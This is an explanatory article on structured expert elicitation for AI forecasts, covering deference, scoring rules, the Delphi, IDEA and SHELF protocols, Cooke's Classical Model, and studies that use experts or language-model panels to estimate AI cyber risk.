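# Structured expert elicitation for AI forecasts: recording judgement separately from group consensus

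## What is a recorded judgement, and how does it differ from a consensus?

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for collecting experts' judgements as probabilities or ranges, using fixed questions, recorded answers and a stated rule for combining them. Researchers and public bodies use it when a decision cannot wait for data, in fields such as nuclear safety, climate change and public health, and more recently in forecasting what artificial intelligence will do. The procedure combines recorded judgements, each of which is one person's dated forecast on a defined question, kept as given. A consensus is agreement among people, however they reached it.

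Ten software testers at one AI company might all say that an AI will do their job in two years. Each may have reached that estimate alone, by noting which tasks in an ordinary working week current models handle and which they fail at. Or one of them, a senior engineer, may have said "two years" at a meeting, and the other nine have repeated it because it sounded right. The answers are the same in both cases, but the first contains ten judgements and the second only one. There are also mixed cases, in which all ten did their own thinking but based it on the same chart.

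In a 2022 forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Sam Clarke suspected that something like the second history lay behind much talk of "AI timelines", or forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Clarke thought few of the people who quoted a date had worked one out, and that everyone's knowledge might trace back to the same ten or so people. Listeners would then think they had more evidence than they did. Clarke gave no count to support this. There is some reason, though, to look for an explanation when ten people on one team give identical answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

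### Why AI forecasts rest on judgement

Forecasters could try extending a trend line instead of asking the testers. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and tracks the length of task, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, and the later data suggested a faster pace. Sarma and colleagues report that the longer trend put week-long projects within reach of AI agents by the late 2020s, while the recent one put them within reach by late 2026 or early 2027.

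Somebody has to choose between those two lines, because the data do not settle the choice. They must also judge whether the trend will continue, since extrapolation assumes it will and cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough. A tester who wants to know about testing must judge how closely METR's tasks resemble the job. So a forecast based on a chart still contains a good deal of judgement. The statistician O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, accepts that judgement is always subjective and asks people to make it as carefully and scientifically as they can.

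### What a forecast has to contain

"Two years" is not yet a forecast that anyone could check. It lacks an event, and it lacks a probability.

The event needs resolution criteria, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it has happened. For the testers, the question might read: "By 31 December 2028, will AI systems close at least 90% of the company's test tickets for a full month, with no human working on them?" The wording can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the "full automation of labour" was 2116, 69 years later.

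Prediction platforms must settle on something verifiable. Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the target and probably makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord, discussing his 2026 essay *Broad timelines*, defends a vaguer target because a precise question about AI replacing 99% of remote jobs leaves forecasters arguing over the last 1%, which may have little to do with when AI transforms the world. That is a fair reason to use a vague target in private thinking, but it doesn't help someone who wants to score the forecast later.

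For an event with a deadline, the forecaster gives a single probability, such as 40%. For a date or a quantity, the forecaster gives quantiles, values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical application, collects a median, which the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, along with a range that the expert thinks has a 50% chance of containing the truth and a wider one with a 90% chance.

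Ord shows how much information a forecast loses when it is reduced to a single number. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. If he summarised this as "four years", most people would take him to mean "between three and five". The ten testers may also use one phrase for several different forecasts: one may mean the median, another the most likely year and a third the earliest date worth worrying about.

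A record also needs a date, because forecasters change their minds. Ord notes that, since 2023, Kokotajlo's distribution on the question about remote jobs has moved towards later years and Ege Erdil's has moved towards earlier ones. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo. Quoting their 2023 figures without the date would misreport what both now think.

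### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so it can only be tested over a series of forecasts. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that four in five of the events to which a forecaster assigns 80% should occur.

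Passing it can be easy. Where rain falls on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone with washing to hang out. What this forecaster lacks is informativeness: how narrow or decisive a forecast is compared with a vague baseline. For yes-or-no questions Hanea and colleagues take fifty-fifty as the baseline and measure the distance from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

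I(p) = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

This gives 0 for a forecast of 50%, about 0.19 for 80% and about 0.49 for 95%. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so a forecaster can be highly informative and wrong. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) found that the more informative experts in a World Health Organization exercise on foodborne disease tended to be less accurate. Across 72 experts, the rank correlation between informativeness and statistical accuracy (a test of calibration for quantile forecasts) was −0.40. Most of that correlation was due to the least accurate experts.

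The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to play the scoring system instead of saying what they thought. For each possible outcome, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if that outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Add these squares together, then average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For a forecast of 80%:

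- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28

A forecast of 50% scores 0.50 either way. (Many later writers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 1.)

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Claiming certainty or saying 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.40. Brier also compared a forecaster's score with the score from always giving the overall frequency of rain. In his table of ten real forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones. Because the score depends on how uncertain the events were,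 Hanea and colleagues warn against comparing people who answered different questions.

### Surveys, elicitations, aggregates and consensus

In a survey, each person answers a questionnaire. Surveys differ from structured elicitation in degree. Baret, Révai and colleagues, describing the OECD's work on expert ratings of AI capabilities, list the one-shot survey as an elicitation protocol, alongside others that add test questions, feedback or discussion. The office poll that produced "two years" falls short of even a one-shot survey because it had no defined event, no probabilities and no rule for combining the answers.

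An aggregate is a number computed from several recorded judgements by a stated rule, and it doesn't require agreement. If five testers give the ticket question 10% and five give it 90%, the mean is 50%, which nobody believes. A reader who sees only the mean will mistake a split team for an undecided one. A head count isn't a probability either. If nine out of ten testers think the event is more likely than not, that doesn't mean they give it a 90% chance.

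Consensus describes how far a group of people agrees, so organisers who report it have to say how much agreement counts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, fixed its threshold in advance. On a five-point scale, at least 90% of the answers had to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. For continuous estimates, the study reported means and distributions instead. The threshold is strict, and the study treats items that pass it as reflecting genuine agreement. But the experts answered in successive rounds, and between rounds they saw histograms of one another's ratings along with the written reasons. The final ratings show how closely the experts ended up agreeing, but the first-round answers are needed to measure how much of that agreement existed beforehand.

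Health economists have more experience with this choice, and they mostly avoid asking experts to agree. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* covers 20 studies, of which 14 combined individual judgements arithmetically and three sought consensus without explaining why. One reason researchers gave for combining judgements arithmetically was that consensus produces overconfident, narrow ranges. In one pilot, the group's consensus median healing time was longer than its time for 70% of patients to heal, which is impossible because half the patients must heal before 70% can.

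Baret and colleagues had a case for seeking consensus, because their experts were rating what AI could already do, which is knowable. If one computer scientist knows of a system that performs the task, the others should hear about it and change their answers. After the discussion, the organisers invited the experts to revise their survey ratings, but none did, although several had explained in the meeting how they would change them. The OECD therefore had to combine ratings from before the discussion with a qualitative account of where the discussion had ended up. Elicitation procedures avoid this problem if they collect a second estimate after the discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, takes an estimate and a written rationale from each expert alone, holds a discussion, then takes a revised estimate, and does not require the experts to agree or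 change their estimates.

### One's own evidence and other people's opinions

A tester who says "two years" because the senior engineer said so may sincerely believe it, but she would have given a different answer if she had relied only on her own knowledge of testing and AI.

Writers on internet forums about rationality and effective altruism distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered belief. Michael Aird's 2021 post *Independent impressions* defines an independent impression as what a person would believe without updating on the fact that others disagree. It can take account of other people's reasons, so far as the person knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold their view. An all-things-considered belief takes that fact into account as well. According to a forum encyclopaedia entry, *Independent impression*, the idea goes back to a blog comment in which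 Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the present name.

Deferring often makes sense for the person who does it, but it makes the answers less useful to whoever later counts them. If the senior engineer has followed AI closely for ten years and the tester has not, moving towards his number will probably improve the forecast she uses to plan her career. But her "two years" now repeats his evidence and leaves out whatever she knew about the awkward parts of testing. If nine people do the same, the group loses nine sets of observations and appears more certain than before. (How much accuracy is lost depends on how correlated people's errors are, which a later section covers.) *Dangers of deference* also points out that people who borrow an opinion don't get the detail that generated it,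 so they cannot update it correctly when new evidence arrives. The engineer may change his mind in June while his colleagues are still repeating his old number in December.

*EA Concepts*, a draft reference entry, illustrates the loss with Aaron and Max, who are equally good at forecasting the weather. Aaron's impression is a 60% chance of rain, and Max's is 80%. Aaron speaks first, so Max averages the two and reports 70%. Aaron then averages his own 60% with Max's 70% and ends at 65%. If both had stated their impressions before updating, both would have ended at 70%. An organiser who records their answers after this conversation gets 65% and 70%, which looks like close agreement even though they began 20 points apart. The mean of those answers, 67.5%, gives Aaron's impression five eighths of the weight because he spoke first.

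Aird recommends that people keep track of both their own impression and their all-things-considered belief, say which one they are giving, and act on the second. One commenter objected that if everybody acts on the same blended view, a community may put too much effort into the most likely scenario. Aird replied that people can hedge, and that nobody has time to form a well-informed impression of every topic relevant to their career. This dispute matters little for recording forecasts, since both sides want people to state their impressions.

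It is less certain that people can separate their own view from one that defers to others. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years. He said he usually states figures closer to his view before deference, to avoid starting a chain of people deferring to one another, but he could not fully separate the two because his views came from talking to many different people. *Independent impression* recounts a similar worry that the economist Robin Hanson raised in 2009, that there are many degrees of indirection between checking a fact oneself and taking it on trust. The testers are somewhere in that range. A tester who fills in the form alone, before seeing any colleague's answer, gives an independent estimate, but it is probably not an independent impression if she has heard "two years" every week since March.

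## How do structured elicitation protocols work?

Once each tester has written down an independent estimate, the organisers have to decide whether to show the testers one another's answers, whether to let them talk, and whether to ask for a second estimate. They also need a way to combine the ten answers into one. Delphi, IDEA and SHELF are three widely used protocols that specify these choices in advance. All three start with private answers, and they differ most in how they handle disagreement among the testers.

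### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Each expert reads briefing material and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the answers agree, where they differ and the reasons given for outlying answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers converge. Because the experts never meet, they don't know whether an estimate came from a senior colleague or a new one.

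Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early trial in 1963. Seven experts, taking the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. The trial showed that the procedure makes estimates converge, but nobody could check the correct number, so it left open whether the estimates became more accurate.

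Delphi is slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months. Several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants. Many organisers now fix the number of rounds beforehand instead of waiting for convergence, which at least stops them from adding rounds until the experts agree.

### IDEA, with a worked example

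Anca Hanea and colleagues set out the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) in 2017, and Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a practical guide the following year. Experts first look into the question alone and record an estimate. They then see everyone's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, but they do not have to agree. Each expert records a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think critically.

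In the four-step question format, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally her confidence, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first makes her consider how low and how high the value could be before she commits to a best guess. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts the format because it reduces overconfidence.

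Suppose four of the software testers answer this question: "What percentage of the test tickets the company opens in December 2028 will AI systems close with no human working on them?" The numbers here are invented.

| Expert | First estimate: best guess (range, confidence) | Second estimate: best guess (range, confidence) | Second range, rescaled to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 70 (50–90, 80%) | 50 (30–70, 80%) | 30–70 |
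| Ben | 30 (20–45, 50%) | 30 (20–45, 50%) | 14–54 |
| Carla | 60 (40–75, 80%) | 60 (40–75, 80%) | 40–75 |
| Dan | 20 (10–30, 60%) | 30 (15–60, 60%) | 10–70 |

During the discussion, Asha realises that she has been counting tickets that an AI closes and a person then approves. The question excludes those, so she lowers her answer to 50. Carla mentions that about a quarter of the tickets are repeat runs of old tests, which AI agents already close. Dan didn't know this, so he raises both his best guess and his upper limit. Ben and Carla hear nothing that changes their minds, so they keep their answers.

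Asha changed her estimate to correct a misreading, and Dan changed his because of new evidence. The table would look the same if Dan had raised his to 30 only because the other three had given higher estimates, so the organisers also need a written rationale with each estimate.

The four ranges are not yet comparable, because Ben is only 50% sure of his and Carla is 80% sure of hers. Hemming's guide stretches or shrinks each side of the range in proportion:

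lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (80 ÷ confidence)

For Ben this gives 30 − (30 − 20) × (80 ÷ 50) = 14, and the same calculation on the other side gives 54. It is a rough rule, since it assumes that uncertainty grows in a straight line. With equal weights, the mean of the second best guesses is 42.5%, against 45% for the first, and the averaged 80% range runs from about 24% to 67%. (Organisers can also weight the experts by their past accuracy, using scoring methods such as Roger Cooke's, which the next section covers.)

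The best guesses spanned 50 points before the discussion and 30 points after it. IDEA records the remaining disagreement, but readers can see it only if the organisers publish the four rows as well as the mean.

### SHELF and the rational impartial observer

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. It begins much as IDEA does, with each expert privately stating plausible limits, a median, and quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's judgements and shows everyone all the curves, and the experts discuss why the curves differ.

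The group then produces one distribution together. People who each defended their own belief would rarely agree on one, so the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would think after seeing all the individual judgements and listening to the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's answer and reads back some of its implications, such as a 5% chance of a value above 80. If those seem wrong, the group adjusts its judgements.

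The four testers might settle on a median of 42, with a 50% chance that the true value lies between 30 and 55. Ben can accept this and still think 30 is the best guess, because he is only agreeing on what an outside observer would reasonably conclude. This approach has an advantage over a mean because the observer can give Carla's estimate more weight than Asha's if Carla has counted the tickets and Asha has not. The simple IDEA average gives each tester's estimate a quarter of the weight.

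In SHELF, the group weighs its members' judgements in conversation, so a confident senior person can shape what the group decides an impartial observer would believe, and only a good facilitator will stop this. SHELF also doesn't require a second private estimate. A reader can compare the group's curve with the first-round curves, but can't tell whether an expert who agreed to it was persuaded or just tired. IDEA keeps a more useful record for a developer that wants to know what its staff individually believe. SHELF suits a user who needs a single distribution for a model and trusts the facilitator.

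### Does Delphi improve accuracy?

A panel's organisers could save months by averaging the first-round answers and stopping there, so further rounds need to justify the extra time. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on this in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels did better than the average of separate individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

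That is decent evidence for using some structure. But many of the experiments tested students on general-knowledge questions and gave them little more than an average as feedback. They are weaker evidence about specialists exchanging reasons, and very weak evidence about forecasts of a technology several years ahead.

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from Harold Sackman of RAND, who argued in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that its users wrote poor questionnaires, didn't state how they chose their "experts", and rarely tested whether the results were reliable. He thought that anonymity freed panellists from responsibility for their answers and that showing them the group's position pressured outliers to conform. If so, the procedure itself would produce convergence. He recommended that people stop using conventional Delphi until it had a scientific basis.

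Peter Goldschmidt and Joseph Coates both replied the same year. Goldschmidt agreed that there had been many bad Delphi studies but objected that Sackman was blaming the method for its worst applications. Coates argued that Delphi was meant for questions where no better method was available, and that it was more useful for showing participants how complicated an issue was than for producing a reliable consensus.

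Goldschmidt's reply works against the complaints about questionnaires and sampling, which a careful organiser can fix. It works less well against the complaint about conformity, since showing people the group's answers is part of the method itself. Coates largely concedes the point that matters for forecasting: if the benefit is a better understanding of the issue, the final agreement should not carry extra weight as evidence. Rowe and Wright's tally suggests that revision helps more often than it hurts, so Sackman's remedy looks too strong. His suspicion of convergence still stands, and organisers can address it by publishing the first-round answers. (Experiments on social influence, which a later section covers, test the suspicion more directly.)

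### From benchmark scores to cyber risk

One use of IDEA in AI is to estimate risks that benchmarks don't measure. Benchmarks measure which test problems a model can solve, but a regulator wants to know how much more damage criminals will do with it. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, experts considered a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks a large American company. They estimated the probability of one step, that the group succeeds in creating malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put this probability at 25% if the group had no AI assistance.

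The experts saw five problems from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in 330. For each problem, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' model could solve and estimated the chance of success. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

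The researchers invited twenty people and eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway. The researchers also dropped the answers of two who had misread the question. The results for the harder problems therefore come from five people, in discussion groups of three and two.

On average, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest problems would raise it to 40–65%. The published individual answers for the fourth problem show that discussion narrowed the spread within each group, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from about 18 points to 25. The three people in Group A began at 40%, 55% and 60%, and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in Group B began at 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%. On the hardest problem, Group A finished at 70–75% and Group B at 38%.

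Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard technical problems. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than the exercises, so success at an exercise is weak evidence of success at the real task. Anyone who saw only Group B's final answers would have reported two experts in perfect agreement. With so few people, the groups may have differed from the start, and the organisers had deliberately placed colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. But the experts discussed each problem before moving on to the next, so other people's views had already influenced their "first" estimates on later problems. One Group B member explained a first estimate on the last problem by citing what the discussion had taught them to look for.

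Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a problem once or reliably. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the same research programme's later account of its method, addresses the question of reliability by defining a solved problem as one the model gets right more than nine times in ten. Some experts also said that seeing the problems in order of difficulty had raised their estimates slightly.

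### A larger cyber study

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. They built nine risk models, each combining the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts could cover only one of the models, a ransomware attack on a smaller business, because it alone could require 50 estimates from each person, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability.

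The experts gave first estimates in their own time, met for an online discussion, and then gave second estimates. Superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, ran the discussion. To save effort, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the assumed capability of the AI. This may partly be an artefact, since probabilities, unlike head counts, cannot exceed 100%. A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same number for every level of capability. Nobody might have noticed these in a two-hour meeting, but the researchers could find them afterwards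 because the answers were recorded.

Between the first and second rounds, the spread in the nine experts' answers fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55 on a measure that Lorenz and Fritz calculated. Most of the disagreement remained, so the researchers carried it into the result. They fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, then ran the risk model thousands of times, drawing all the inputs for each run from one randomly chosen expert. The final distribution reflects both experts who expect a large increase in damage and experts who expect hardly any. It would have been much narrower if the researchers had averaged the answers first.

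Murray, Quarks and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's mean, as people might if they took disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. It measures deference more than skill, because an expert who confidently and correctly disagreed with the group would score badly. The researchers accept that the whole panel could be far from the truth.

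Little outcome data exists to test any of these estimates. The methodology paper describes one small check on the baseline figures. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending the list to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. This suggests that one reviewer could catch fairly obvious errors, but it doesn't show that experts can estimate the effect of an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

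Regulators are nevertheless asking for such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is. It lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from specialists among the obstacles.

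### A Delphi study with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose rule for consensus the previous section described, is a much larger Delphi study. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Only nine experts reported working at a frontier AI company.

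For each of 24 risks, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices continue, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic steps. With current practices, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, compared with 12% assuming pragmatic steps. Even with those steps, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

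These percentages need careful reading because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Two experts who both said 20% may have had different events in mind, one far more likely than the other. Experts in the study also disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The study presents the figures as summaries of belief and does not claim that they match real-world frequencies.

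The study does report consensus for the ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Among items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the consensus threshold, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The authors take this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly exposed, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the experts must have answered 5, which nearly satisfies the requirement that most answers lie on the median. A median of 3 can occur even if far fewer than half answered 3. The required share is also inconsistent, at 60% of answers in the paper but 50% in its supplement.

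It is harder to say how much the experts influenced one another, because the published analysis does not compare their first-round and last-round answers. The data are public, so somebody could make the comparison. Two features of the design would affect the result. The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. The feedback between rounds also included an AI-written summary of the experts' comments, and if the summary left out a good argument, many experts may have missed it.

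### Language models as the panel

A panel that needs a month of part-time work from scarce specialists cannot estimate thousands of quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts, each with a written background and outlook, and compared its answers with those of the nine human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. After a human expert had looked through the simulated estimates for implausible values, the researchers used them for all nine of their risk models.

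Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels more widely, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the first test, they hid one AI agent's known score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked for an estimate of the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell below zero on two of the benchmarks, so the panels were evidently using knowledge about the agents.

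The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human panels on questions with no known answer. On the malware question from the pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, and the Claude panel by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6. An earlier simulation by the pilot team had most closely matched the more conservative human experts. When humans disagree this much, a simulated panel will almost inevitably resemble some of them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the panel is right.

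The models' estimates differed more from humans' on questions about the distant future. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the median was about 65 millimetres for both models and 120 for the humans. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

The method's clearest advantage is that researchers can easily repeat it with new data, whereas they could not reconvene the original experts for every new dataset. When the researchers added ice-sheet observations published after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%.

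Five simulated experts may not amount to five separate judgements, because all five come from one model with the same training, and the written personas change only the instructions. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the personas read a summary of one another's views, the difference within a model shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. In a separate test on the malware question, they replaced the varied personas with five identical ones, and the panel's estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points.

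The briefing for a question about ransom payments said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five simulated experts on GPT-5.1, and four of the five on Claude, multiplied the two figures and started from a number that was far too low. A simple tally would have shown eight of the ten experts, across two companies' models, supporting the wrong starting point. The researchers found the problem by comparing the answers with the human panel's and reading the models' written reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

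Using models from several companies helps somewhat. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models and the spread in the first round as better signs of uncertainty than the spread at the end. But different companies train their models on much of the same public text. If an influential report overestimates the number of ransomware gangs, several models may have learned its figure, just as several human analysts may have read the report. An organiser can at least ask the analysts which of them has seen evidence that never reached the internet.

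## How are experts' forecasts scored, weighted and combined?

The IDEA average in the previous section gave Asha, Ben, Carla and Dan a quarter of the weight each. That is fair if nobody knows which of them forecasts well. Organisers can try to find out by adding questions whose answers they can check.

### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed the Classical Model in 1988. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane call it the best-known method for evaluating experts' performance when combining their judgements, but warn that it takes a fair amount of work.

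Besides the questions the organisers care about, each expert answers seed questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For the testers, one might be "How many tickets will the company open next week?" For every question, the expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% (the median) and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

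The calibration score measures how far the observed shares, s, depart from those expected shares, p:

I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, applied to a whole set of answers. For a calibrated expert who answers n seed questions, 2nI(s,p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is a p-value calculated from that distribution. It is the probability that a calibrated expert would, by chance, get a value at least as large as this expert's. Here are some possible results for 20 seed questions.

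| True answers in the four bins | I(s,p) | 2nI(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 (expert A) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.15 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.31 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 (expert B) | 0.51 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

Expert B's 90% ranges missed the truth ten times out of 20, when they should have missed it twice, and B's score is far lower than A's. The score falls much less for the expert in the last row, whose ranges are too wide and never miss, because even a calibrated expert would fairly often have no misses in 20 questions. The score also depends on the number of questions. An expert with B's pattern on 12 questions, three in each bin, would score about 0.007, nearly fifty times as much as B.

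The second score, information, measures how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than an even spread over a set range. For each question, the analyst chooses a range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin. If rᵢ is the share of the range that each of the expert's bins takes up, the information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). For example, on a question about a percentage, with a range of 0 to 100 for simplicity, Expert A's values of 10, 40 and 80 give a score of 0.13, while Expert B's values of 35, 40 and 45 give 1.76.

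An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If A's and B's information scores averaged 0.13 and 1.76 over all the seed questions, A's product would be 0.13 and B's about 0.0002. A would get 99.8% of the weight even without a cut-off, although B is 13 times as informative. Calibration usually dominates the product like this. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. The best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

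Cooke's theory requires a cut-off but doesn't specify where to put it. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits the statistician Simon French with the usual solution of choosing the cut-off at which the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these exercises, prefers one so low that everybody keeps some weight. The choice matters to anyone who reads the result as a panel's view. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the optimised combination gave all the weight to the best single expert, so its scores were identical to that expert's.

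### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 32 of the 33 studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the analysts chose the weights to do well on those questions. The fair test would use the questions the organisers care about, but researchers can't observe those answers, so they set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

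Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

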